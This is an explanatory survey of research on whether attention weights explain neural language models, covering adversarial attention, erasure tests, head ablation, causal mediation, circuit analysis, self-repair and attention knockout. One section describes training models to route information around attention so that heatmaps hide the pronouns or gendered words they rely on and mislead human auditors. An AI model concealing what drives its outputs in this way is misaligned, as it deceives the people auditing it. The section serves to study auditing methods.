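### Why so many weights fit one prediction

A little algebra shows why the adversarial search succeeds so often. In a two-class model of this kind, write $h_i$ for the vector of word $i$ and $\theta$ for the parameters of the output layer. Leaving out any constant term, the prediction is

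$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_i \alpha_i h_i\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i z_i\Big), \qquad z_i = \theta \cdot h_i$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each word contributes a single number $z_i$, and the prediction depends only on their weighted average. Suppose that three words have $z$ values of 4, 2 and 0. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give an average of 2, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. Both predictions are 0.88, although the two heatmaps have nothing in common.

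*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) argued that Jain and Wallace's search was bound to find something. An average IMDB review in this dataset has 179 tokens, so the search can vary 178 weights freely while holding only one number steady.

The shuffling result is harder to dismiss, because random shuffling involves no search. Shuffling leaves the average nearly unchanged if most words have similar $z$ values, which can happen when a BiLSTM has spread the same evidence over many positions. The function $\sigma$ can also make a change in the average look small. Raising the average by 0.48 moves a prediction from 0.010 to only 0.016, but the same increase moves a prediction of 0.50 to 0.62. Attention may therefore have affected some of the confident predictions more than the change in output suggested.

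### Erasing weights until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test, which was whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how the encoder had changed the original words. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some models had one attention layer over all the words, while others combined words into sentences and then sentences into a document. Serrano and Smith edited only the last attention layer, setting chosen weights to zero and renormalising the rest.

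They first erased the largest attention weight and, separately, a random one for comparison. Erasing the largest usually had the bigger effect, as expected if attention weights reflect importance. But in models that attend to sentences, 84% to 90% of decisions, depending on the dataset, stayed the same after either erasure. Even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by as much as 0.4, erasing it often had hardly any more effect.

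The same algebra helps here. Let $z_i$ now measure how strongly item $i$ favours the predicted class over a rival class, and let $\bar z$ be the weighted average. Erasing item $i$ and renormalising changes the average by

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(\bar z - z_i)$$

Erasing an item with a weight of 0.6 has no effect if its $z_i$ equals the average. Erasing an item with a weight of 0.1 lowers the average by 0.56 if its $z_i$ is 5 above the average. If $z_i$ is below the average, erasing the item makes the model more certain of its decision. The attention weight does not show which of these cases applies.

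Next, Serrano and Smith erased items one after another until the predicted class changed. They compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by the product of gradient and weight. A good ranking should change the decision after few erasures. The attention order often beat the random order, but the gradient order did much better, and the product order was often slightly better still. For every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many texts as those where the attention order needed fewer.

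Many decisions flipped very late under all four orders. In some models that attend over hundreds of words, the typical decision didn't flip until nearly every word had been removed. Serrano and Smith traced part of this to the encoder. Decisions flipped sooner when they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that combines each word only with its close neighbours, and much sooner when they used no encoder. In the models without an encoder, the attention order was also about as good as, or better than, the gradient order.

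Erased items may have been important even if the decision flips only after many erasures. If five sentences in a question each show that it is about sport, erasing any four leaves the decision intact, although all five contributed to it. Serrano and Smith mention this redundancy. Their comparison between rankings is stronger evidence than the raw number of erasures, because every ranking is tested on the same redundant text.

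### Training the whole model as an adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace had found but objected to the adversarial weights. A model computes its attention weights using parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had instead chosen new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any actual model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that people use attention as *an* explanation, not the only one, so a second explanation needn't refute the first.

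They first checked whether the models needed attention at all. They trained the same models with uniform weights, so every word counted equally, and compared F1 scores (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right). The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both news datasets.

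They also trained eight copies of a model from different random starting points. The copies learned similar attention weights on short film review sentences. On diabetes notes that the model judged negative, the weights already varied widely between copies, so an adversary with different weights is less impressive there.

To build a fairer adversary, they trained a complete second model, $a$, to imitate the predictions of the original model, $b$, with different attention. The training minimised

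$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the two models' predictions, and the second rewards a difference between their attention weights. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the weights further apart. The adversary must use the same parameters for every text, so it is much more constrained than a separate search for each text.

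Adversarial training still succeeded on some datasets. On IMDB, one adversary's attention reached an average divergence of 0.615 from the original model's, close to the maximum of 0.69, while its predictions differed by an average of 0.022 and its F1 score stayed at 0.905. On the diabetes notes, a divergence of 0.41 did not lower the F1 score, but at 0.65 the score dropped to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is fairly easy to manipulate, though Jain and Wallace's method had made it look easier than it is.

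"Attention is not not Explanation" (2019) tested a trained model's attention weights by using them in a simpler model, which processes each word without seeing its neighbours. The attention weights stayed fixed while the rest of the simpler model was trained. If the weights were arbitrary, this model should do no better with them than with uniform weights.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | IMDB |
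|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most on three of the four datasets and nearly tied with the adversary's on the fourth, anaemia. On both film review datasets, the adversary's weights were worse than uniform ones.

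This is good evidence that ordinary attention picks out words that are informative on their own, but weaker evidence about how the BiLSTM reached its predictions. The IMDB adversary predicted as well as the original even though its attention weights were useless to the simple model, so its accuracy must have come from information in the word vectors. The original BiLSTM has the same kind of vectors and could have used them too.

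### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered someone who wants an auditor to believe that a model ignores certain words, such as "she" or "Mr". They added a penalty to the training objective. If the attention mass on the forbidden words is $m$, the penalty is

$$-\lambda \log(1-m)$$

which is 4.6λ when $m$ is 0.99 and only 0.01λ when $m$ is 0.01. The model can satisfy it by moving attention elsewhere while it goes on using the words.

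One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues made gender a useful clue by removing most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data. A BiLSTM normally put about half its attention on words that reveal gender. With the penalty, it put only 0.08% on those words, and its accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Without the gender words, a model reached 93.3% accuracy.

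That gap is only three points, so a second task is more convincing. The model had to label biographies by gender, and the labels depended entirely on the pronouns. Without pronouns, a BiLSTM reached 63.3%. With the pronouns present and the penalty applied, it scored 100% while giving them less than a millionth of one percent of its attention. The penalty also worked on BERT, even when Pruthi and colleagues applied it to whichever head attended most to the forbidden words. It failed only on film reviews with an unrelated sentence attached, where the simpler models lost much of their accuracy along with their attention to the review.

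The hidden words still affected the prediction in ways that a heatmap doesn't show. In the BiLSTM, the recurrent encoder had copied information about the pronouns into the vectors of nearby words. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, the model still labelled over 99% of the biographies correctly. A model without an encoder couldn't copy information this way and had instead made the pronouns' vectors longer. A weight of 0.01 on a vector 100 times as long contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the original. Setting this model's small weights on the pronouns to zero reduced its accuracy to about 50%, so it relied heavily on those weights even though a heatmap would barely shade the pronouns.

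Three graduate students then judged 50 of the occupation models' predictions with each kind of heatmap. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when shown ordinary attention and none when shown the penalised model's attention, but they rated the penalised model's heatmaps nearly as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4). Heatmaps from an adversarial model like Wiegreffe and Pinter's also hid gender but scored only 1.00, because they tended to highlight a single uninformative word.

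Three people are too few to show how often such a trick would work. The training results are solid, though, and they matter for audits because an auditor who sees only the attention weights can't tell whether the developer trained the model to hide something. They are weaker evidence about ordinary models, which aren't trained to route information around their attention.

### One text or two

Most of these experiments used classifiers that read a single text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that this choice explains much of the disagreement. Such a classifier scores each word by comparing its vector with one fixed vector learned in training, so the score doesn't depend on any question or second sentence. Vashishth and colleagues regard this kind of attention as a gate that scales each word's contribution according to the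 word's own vector. In translation, the scores also depend on the words written so far, and in question answering they also depend on the question.

They replaced the attention weights with uniform ones, either from the start of training or only after training. They also shuffled the attention weights of trained models. The table gives the loss in accuracy, or in BLEU for translation.

| Task and dataset | Normal score | Uniform from the start | Uniform after training | Shuffled after training |
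|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Language inference (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Question answering (CNN) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

The language inference result follows from the model's design. The hypothesis influences the weights on the premise's words, but the classifier receives only the weighted average of the premise. With uniform weights, no information about the hypothesis reaches the classifier, and accuracy falls to about 34%, close to chance for three labels. The drop shows that attention is the only connection between the two sentences in this model, but it doesn't show that a large weight identifies a word that mattered.

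Translation is a better test, because the decoder also keeps a record of the words written so far. A translation model trained with uniform attention weights from the start lost a third of its score, and one that had uniform or shuffled weights imposed later lost nearly all of its score.

A model can translate well even if its attention weights don't match what a reader expects. Pruthi and colleagues trained English-to-German models with a penalty for attending to the source word that corresponds to each output word. In one model, attention on those words fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, while the BLEU score fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. A stronger penalty cut this attention to 1.1% and the score to 20.6, still better than the 18.5 of a model with uniform weights. In simpler tasks such as reversing a sequence, some penalised models attended one or two positions away from the right word, and others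 put all their attention on the first position.

Vashishth and colleagues conclude that the attention weights of single-text classifiers don't reflect the model's reasoning. The small losses support this better than the comparison with a gate does, because a person could still learn something about the prediction from a gate that reliably shut out irrelevant words.

### Is an attention edit a clean intervention?

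Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, drew on the philosophy of science to reach a stronger conclusion, that attention layers over text can't provide causal explanations at all. They object that changing attention isn't a surgical intervention. In the theory of causation, a surgical intervention changes one factor and nothing else except that factor's effects. For example, someone who turns a barometer's needle by hand moves it without changing the air pressure, and learns that the needle doesn't cause storms.

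Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the experimenter claims to have changed. It doesn't defeat the claim that replacing one whole row of attention weights with another changed the output for a particular text. In Jain and Wallace's models, the word vectors stayed fixed, and the weights could affect the prediction only through the weighted average. The edit does cut the weights off from the parameters that normally produce them, but any direct intervention on a variable cuts it off from its usual causes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods for interpreting neural networks, treats a network's computation as a complete causal graph, and on that view the claim is an ordinary causal one.

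A claim about a single weight is less secure because renormalising the row also raises the other weights, as in the green jacket edit. Such an edit can show only that moving weight from one word to certain others had an effect.

Claims about words are even harder to support if a recurrent encoder has mixed information between the words' vectors. Pruthi and colleagues' BiLSTM kept almost all its accuracy with no attention on the pronouns, but it still used information from them. A model without an encoder doesn't have this problem, because each vector contains information about only one word.

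The objection applies most strongly to claims about what the model would have predicted if it had attended to something else without intervention. A trained model would attend differently only if its input or parameters were different, which would usually change the word vectors too. Editing the attention weights alone cannot reproduce that situation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that edited weights are unlike any the model would produce, and Jain and Wallace had conceded that their adversarial weights might be unlikely ones for the model. In Vashishth and colleagues' table, uniform weights lowered the IMDB model's score by 0.8 points when it was trained with them and by 6.3 when they were imposed only after training. In translation, the losses were 10.4 and 29.4. Much of the damage from an edit can therefore come from the mismatch between the new weights and parameters that had adapted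 to the old ones.

This makes large effects harder to interpret than small ones. When strange weights ruin a translation, their strangeness may be the cause. But a classification that stays the same under strange weights didn't depend much on where the weight went, and Jain and Wallace's results are still evidence of that. The complaint is valid against their further step of treating the adversarial heatmap as an equally good explanation, since the original model would never have produced it.

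One partial remedy is to use only values that the model produces. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a Stanford AI Lab introduction to causal methods for studying models, centres on interchange interventions, which replace part of a model's internal state with the state it computed for another input. Each part is then realistic, but the combination may never occur in normal use.

### Effect and explanation since 2020

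The dispute mixed two claims. One is that attention affects the output, which an experimenter can test by changing the attention. The other is that a person can learn why the model gave that output by looking at the attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues' model without an encoder supports the first claim but not the second. Its predictions depended on its attention to the pronouns, but its heatmap showed almost no sign of this.

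Wiegreffe and Pinter further divided the second claim by distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe how the model reached its output. The students' ratings in Pruthi and colleagues' study measure plausibility, and the misleading heatmaps scored well. Faithfulness requires evidence from inside the model. On faithfulness, Wiegreffe and Pinter were closer to Jain and Wallace than their title suggests, and they advised caution to anyone looking for the one true account of how a model links its input to its output in its attention.

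Work on the first claim has continued under the name "causal interpretability". *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how intervening on attention heads became one of the field's key methods.

Some people still offer the weights themselves as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) predicts which laws apply to a legal case and presents the most-attended sentences as a partial explanation. It repeats the argument that an explanation needn't be the only one, and tests how the predictions change when those sentences are removed. Removing text avoids some of the problems with editing weights, but a changed prediction shows only that those sentences mattered. To show that attention ranks sentences well, one also has to remove others for comparison, as Serrano and Smith did.

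In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a large language model not to use a certain word and compared the cases where it obeyed with those where it used the word anyway. Among the cases with the strongest pull towards the word, where most failures occurred, the attention mass on the forbidden word was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the mass on "do not" was 0.006 in both. These averages over heads and layers give no sign that the failures came from attending too much to the forbidden word or too little to "do not", but they could hide a difference confined to a few heads.

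## What changing attention patterns shows about single heads

Averaging over all of a transformer's heads can hide what a few of them do, so since 2019 many experiments have changed one head at a time. The least selective method, head ablation, replaces a head's whole output with zero or an average value. A more selective method replaces only the head's attention pattern, which separates the effect of where the head attends from the effect of what it copies.

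### How many heads a model can lose

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, ablated heads in a trained English-to-French translation transformer and in a BERT model fine-tuned for natural language inference. They multiplied each head's output by a number $\xi_h$, normally 1, and removed a head by setting its $\xi_h$ to 0.

The translation model's encoder has 96 heads. When Michel and colleagues removed them one at a time, only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those eight raised it. For most layers in the two models, performance also stayed about the same when that layer kept only its best head. The main exception was the last cross-attention layer, through which the decoder reads the source sentence. Cutting that layer to one head lowered BLEU by 13.56 points, from a starting score of 36.05.

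Two heads that do the same job both look useless in such a test, because the other one remains each time. Michel and colleagues therefore also removed heads cumulatively, in order of

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on a text. This is the average sensitivity of the loss to a small change in the head's strength. The absolute value matters because a head that helps on some texts and hurts on others would otherwise score near zero. Starting with the lowest $I_h$, they could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's with no noticeable loss. Beyond that, performance fell sharply.

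In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed most of the encoder heads from translation models. They gave each head a gate between 0 and 1, added a penalty on the expected number of open gates, and continued training until most gates closed. An English-to-Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU without 38 of its 48 encoder heads, and a model trained on subtitles lost 0.25 without 44 of its 48.

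The encoder's other parameters kept changing during this training, so the remaining heads could take over the functions of the removed ones. Voita and colleagues' result therefore shows how few heads a translation encoder can work with after such training, while Michel and colleagues' shows how many heads can be removed from a trained model without retraining it.

The heads that survived longest had recognisable roles. Some attended to the neighbouring word, some linked words in a grammatical relation such as verb and object, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. A theoretical paper, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), finds similar specialisation in a simplified model. If the model has $H$ heads and the data contain $F$ hidden features, about $H - F$ heads can be removed without much loss.

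Ablating a head removes both its attention pattern and the values it moves. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted text, describes an ablation that changes only the pattern, making each token attend equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The head still moves information but no longer selects which tokens it comes from. A trained model would almost never produce uniform weights, so the same head's pattern from another prompt is a more realistic replacement.

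### Carrying a pattern into another prompt

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, changed attention patterns in GPT-2 to study gender bias. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, and they take aspirin, which also affects their illness. The drug then affects the illness both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. In GPT-2, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a head's attention pattern corresponds to the aspirin.

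They measure bias as a ratio of two probabilities. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" is the relative change in this ratio, $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 93.

For the attention experiments, they used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse, and "was screaming" fits the farmer. Let $y$ be the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring". If the model associates nurses with women and farmers with men, changing "she" to "he" should raise $y$. The procedure for one head has four runs:

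1. Run the "she" prompt and record $y$ and the head's attention weights.
2. Run the "he" prompt and record the same things. The relative change in $y$ is the total effect.
3. Run the "she" prompt again, but give the head its weights from the "he" run. The relative change in $y$ since the first run is the indirect effect through this head's pattern.
4. Run the "he" prompt with the head's weights held at those from the "she" run. The relative change since the first run is the direct effect, which bypasses the pattern.

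The prompts differ only in their last word, a pronoun, and each token in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The swap therefore changes only one row of attention weights, which sets how much the pronoun attends to "nurse", "farmer" and the rest of the sentence.

On a dataset of such sentences called Winobias, the total effect was 0.25 for the small GPT-2 and 1.05 for the largest. A small GPT-2 with random parameters scored 0.07, so most of the effect comes from training. These figures exclude sentences where the effect was negative and the weakest quarter of the rest. On the full set, the effect was 0.115 for the small model and 0.66 for the largest. The filter is reasonable for finding the heads that carry an effect, since they can only be found in sentences that show one, but it makes the models look more biased than they are on average.

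The small GPT-2 has 144 heads. Carrying over the patterns of ten of them had as much effect as carrying over all 144, and the first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the figure for all 144 is a net effect.

In all but the smallest model, more of the effect passed through the attention patterns than through other paths. The heads also worked fairly independently. The sum of the single-head effects differed from the effect of swapping every head at once by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which is guaranteed in a linear system but not in a transformer.

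Head 10 in layer 5, which Vig had picked out by eye a year earlier, had one of the three largest indirect effects, so changing its attention does change the continuation.

Head 6 in layer 4, another of the three, attends to the person who doesn't fit the stereotype, while head 10 attends to the one who does ("nurse" for "she"). Yet swapping either head's pattern pushes the output in the same direction. Perhaps the two heads copy different things from the words they attend to. Swapping patterns alone can't show whether they do, because it leaves each head's values unchanged.

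### Where a head looks and what it copies

The separation is clearest in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The paper measures success by the difference between the two names' logits, the numbers that a final softmax turns into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

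A second prompt could have the same first clause but end "Mary gave a drink to", making the answer "John". Because GPT-2 reads from left to right, each head has the same keys and values for "Mary" and "John" in that clause in both runs. If a head attends more to "Mary" there in one run and more to "John" in the other, the difference must come from its query at the last word. Using the second run's attention pattern in the first prompt would make the head copy "John" without changing the names it can copy from.

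A third prompt, about Anna and Tom, allows the opposite test. Here the head should attend to the same position as in the first prompt but find another name there. Keeping the original pattern and bringing in the new values would make it copy "Anna". In general, if $a_j$ and $v_j$ are the weights and values in one run, and $a'_j$ and $v'_j$ those in another run with matching positions, the head's output changes by

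$$\sum_j a'_j v'_j - \sum_j a_j v_j = \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\,v_j + \sum_j a'_j (v'_j - v_j)$$

The first sum on the right is the effect of swapping only the pattern. The second is what the new values add once the new pattern is in place.

Wang and colleagues tested separately where heads attend and what they copy. Three late heads, which they called Name Mover Heads, had the strongest direct influence in favour of the right name and gave it an average attention weight of 0.59. To test copying, they passed a name's vector through each head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended to nothing else. The name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

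Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find out what directs the Name Movers' attention. The method replaces one earlier head's output with its output on a different prompt, here one with three unrelated names, and lets the change reach only a chosen input of the later heads. Freezing the other heads at their original outputs keeps the change from reaching that input indirectly. The researchers patched only the Name Movers' queries, leaving their keys and values unchanged. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) had a large effect through the queries. Replacing their outputs shifted the Name Movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John" and reduced the logit difference.

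Wang and colleagues call these four heads S-Inhibition Heads, because they keep attention away from the subject, the name that occurs twice. Heads in earlier layers detect the repetition. The circuit finds the repeated name, directs attention away from it, and copies the other name.

The signal from the S-Inhibition Heads could encode the repeated name or its position. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The table gives the logit difference after each replacement.

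| Information about the name | Position information unchanged | Position information inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From random names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The words of the prompt stayed the same throughout. Inverting the position alone made the model prefer the wrong name, while inverting the name alone only weakened its preference for the right one. When both were inverted, the Name Movers attended to the first "John" and copied it, and the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it normally favours "Mary".

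The full circuit contains 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, as the circuit suggests, adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" as well should cause more wrong answers. Adding one raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. A similar sentence with an extra "John" lowered it to 0.4%, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

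The circuit did less well on a test of completeness. If it were complete, removing some of its heads should harm the circuit and the whole model equally. A search found sets of heads for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, nearly the entire logit difference. Heads outside the circuit's main route could evidently perform some of the same functions.

### When other heads make up for the loss

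When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had started to copy the right name. Two heads that normally push against that name pushed less, and one of them began to push toward it.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair to these two negative heads, which lower the logits of names they attend to. The Name Movers normally draw the negative heads' attention to the right name, so without the Name Movers, the negative heads attend to that name less and suppress it less. Removing the Name Movers also makes the backup heads attend to the name more, because the Name Movers normally reduce that attention.

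Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a model with 7 billion parameters trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They removed entire attention layers while the model completed factual statements. In the examples they show, one later attention layer became more important, while most of the others hardly changed. Some later layers of the other main type, which process each token separately, had been making the most likely next word less likely, and this effect weakened after the removal.

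Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct next token's logit without passing through later components. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect when they replace its output with one from unrelated text. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

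Many heads of the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B showed partial self-repair over a million tokens, and self-repair also appeared in the later layers of other models. The amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes the model compensated so much that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Some of this repair, possibly 30%, requires no response from any other head. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and enlarges everything that remains. If no later component reacts, the logit changes by

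$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been unnecessary, even though the rest of the model did nothing new.

How a head is removed therefore affects how important it looks. Rushing and Nanda examined one head of a smaller Pythia model on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 for 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text, 99% when they replaced it with the head's average output, and 100% when they replaced it with zero. For another head, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping. Wang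 and colleagues had also found zeros unreliable, perhaps because later components depend on a head's average output, so they used averages instead.

These results change how to interpret the 2019 head-removal experiments. Michel and colleagues described most heads as redundant *given the rest of the model*. A head whose removal barely changes the score may contribute little, or it may contribute a good deal that other components can replace. A head's direct effect on the output helps distinguish these cases, but it misses the contribution of heads like the S-Inhibition Heads, which work mainly by changing what later heads attend to.

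### Why a head attends to a word

A pattern swap can show that a head's attention affects the output, and path patching can identify the earlier heads that direct it, but neither method shows which property of the text attracted the attention. Anthropic's earlier diagrams of information flow inside its models didn't show this either, because they treated attention patterns as fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this for Claude Haiku 3.5 in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

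They describe each token's vector as a sum of features, directions that stand for recognisable properties such as "name of an aunt or uncle". A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each vector from a small number of such directions, supplies the features. If the attending token $i$ has features $f_m$ with strengths $\alpha_m$, and token $j$ has features $g_n$ with strengths $\beta_n$, then, apart from scaling, bias terms and reconstruction error, the attention score is

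$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_m \sum_n \alpha_m \beta_n \, f_m^\top W_{QK}\, g_n$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term gives the amount that one pair of features adds to the score or takes away from it.

In one example, the model completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The heads that copied the name to the second "Aunt" attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature of "Sally" only where these heads computed their attention scores, so the heads could still have copied the name if they had attended to it. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

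To get this result, they had to edit roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to edit fewer than half as many. They suspect self-repair, in which a later head starts attending to the name after an earlier one stops. The comparison supports this, since a head with a frozen pattern can't start attending to the name.

A second example shows more clearly what we can learn from editing features but not from swapping attention patterns. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the colour fits the fruit, and another group does so when it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues kept the word "yellow" in the prompt but replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries. The first group then attended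 less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Copying the patterns from the "red" prompt might also have changed the answer, but it wouldn't have shown that the heads were comparing the colour with the fruit.

The method explains attention scores better than attention weights, because the weights also depend on the scores of competing tokens. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores but have no automatic way to find which ones determined the outcome. The features also leave out part of each vector, called the reconstruction error. In a multiple-choice question, the heads attended to an option marked by a "correct answer" feature, but reconstruction error hid much of how the model had produced that feature.

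*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for small sets of directions in which queries and keys align, since that alignment produces high attention scores. In large language models, it finds directions that represent categories of things and directions that represent which items in a text belong together.

All these case studies examine a head on a narrow task, and the same head may do something else in other contexts. Luger and colleagues studied heads across a wide range of text. One head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because its queries and keys match the shared vowel sound. Its values then copy the line break, as a head that repeats literal phrases would, so all its flexibility comes from where it attends.

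Another head, known from earlier work for measuring the width of lines, also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The features of individual examples suggested that it connects the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried the years in turn, the strong attention stopped after 1986. An ablation on text with line breaks would measure only the head's role in tracking line width, while steering with this head would affect all three roles.

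## Blocking attention between chosen words

Attention knockout blocks attention between two chosen positions in the input. Unlike editing single heads, it doesn't require finding the heads that matter first. The experimenter stops the later position from attending to the earlier one in every head of several neighbouring layers, then measures how much less probable the model's answer becomes. If the answer depended on information that moved between those positions in those layers, its probability should fall.

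The experimenter uses a mask, setting the blocked scores to −∞, so the other tokens in each row share the freed weight in proportion. If the blocked tokens had attention mass $m$ in one row of one head, the earlier formula for the change in a head's output becomes

$$o' - o = m\,(\bar v_R - \bar v_B)$$

where $\bar v_B$ is the average value of the blocked tokens and $\bar v_R$ that of the rest, each weighted by attention. A knockout therefore adds something as well as removing something, because the head fills the gap with more of everything else it attends to.

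### How a model recalls a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used attention knockout to study how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Here "Beats Music" is the subject, and "is owned by" expresses the relation. The model predicts the answer at the last position, and only attention can carry information there from the earlier words.

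They tested a GPT-2 model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters on 1,209 such sentences, and GPT-J, with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, on 1,199. They kept only sentences that the model completed correctly. For each sentence, they blocked the last position from attending to the subject and, in a separate test, to all the other earlier words. The block covered a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, nearly a fifth of each model's layers. They repeated each test with the window centred on each layer in turn.

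Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60% of its original value. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. Information about the relation thus seems to reach the last position before information about the subject does. This order held whether the subject came at the start of the sentence or later.

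In GPT-2, they also blocked attention to all the subject's tokens except one. The prediction usually survived when the unblocked token was the subject's last, but typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability when a different token was left unblocked. The last token of "Beats Music" can attend to the whole name, so it is a natural place to collect information about the subject.

Geva and colleagues propose that recall has three steps:

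1. In the early layers, the model adds many facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position of the sentence.
3. The last position attends to the subject, and attention heads extract the fact that fits the relation.

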